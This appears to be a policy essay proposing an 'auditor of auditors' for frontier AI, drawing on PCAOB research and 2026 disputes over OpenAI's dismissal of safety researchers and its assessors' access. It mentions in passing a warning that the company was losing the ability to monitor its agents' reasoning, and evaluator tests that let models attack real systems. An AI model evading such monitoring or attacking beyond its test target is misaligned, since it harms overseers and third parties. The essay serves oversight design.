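Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that inspects accounting firms. It would be a non-profit whose standards the government would approve, and it could examine audits and revoke accreditation. Most findings from two decades of research on the PCAOB are encouraging.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies. He compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors stricter, although countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

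Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the law that created the PCAOB. The auditors who left had been worse on average than those who stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. Frontier AI couldn't lose auditors on that scale and maintain coverage, so a new overseer should give weak auditors time to improve before excluding them.

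Auditors can also come to treat inspections as a checklist. Daniel Aobdia (2018) found that firms put more effort into later audits after inspectors had faulted their work, but tended to do less after a clean inspection. Two decades of inspections haven't made faults rare. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, though the rate across all audits is probably lower because inspectors choose mostly risky ones.

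The overseer also needs protection from leaks. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. The leaks came from people at the PCAOB, some of whom had moved to KPMG or hoped to. Such leaks would be even easier in frontier AI, where the same few hundred people could work for developers, auditors and the overseer.

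China kept PCAOB inspectors out until 2022. It let them in after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. Governments could similarly make access to their markets depend on an inspectable audit, though this would put little pressure on a developer that gives its model away for download.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was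 losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

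OpenAI denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, cites an investigation that found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give more specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

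Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Either way, auditors could learn less, because employees who don't know what they may share will share less. The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect honest employees and make a real breach easier to prove. An audit contract could also require the company to tell an overseer, in confidence, why it had dismissed anyone who served as an auditor's contact.

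The three former employees had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams, and that it gave each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) According to Mowshowitz, all three argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI says it developed the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access with security and independence.

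The assessors have since complained about these limits. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considers them too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access didn't match the promised "employee-like" standard either.

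Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Apollo criticised OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing their four-month pilot, so it doesn't look captured. But Apollo can only complain, while an overseer with authority over both sides could decide whether OpenAI's limits were justified. Every frontier audit contract should at least include the right that Apollo negotiated.

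### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators can also cause harm directly. In 2026, an outside evaluator's misconfigured tests reached the systems of real companies. Tests of hacking skill are especially risky because the model is supposed to attack something, and one wrong network setting can let it attack a real system instead of the practice target.

Rapid growth makes such accidents more likely. New organisations have less experience of isolating tests, and an auditor in a hurry may reuse an old setup without checking it. Accreditation should therefore cover how an organisation runs its tests as well as how well it interprets them. Before a test starts, a second person could confirm that it can't reach the open internet, and an automatic cut-off could stop the test if it does.

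Neither the evaluator nor the developer is a neutral investigator after an accident, because the evaluator may blame the model and the developer may blame the setup. Both also have reason to keep the accident quiet, since they could lose business. An overseer should receive the logs from both and publish enough for other evaluators to check their own setups for the same fault. Aviation authorities have long investigated accidents separately from deciding who should pay for them, which encourages people to report mistakes early.
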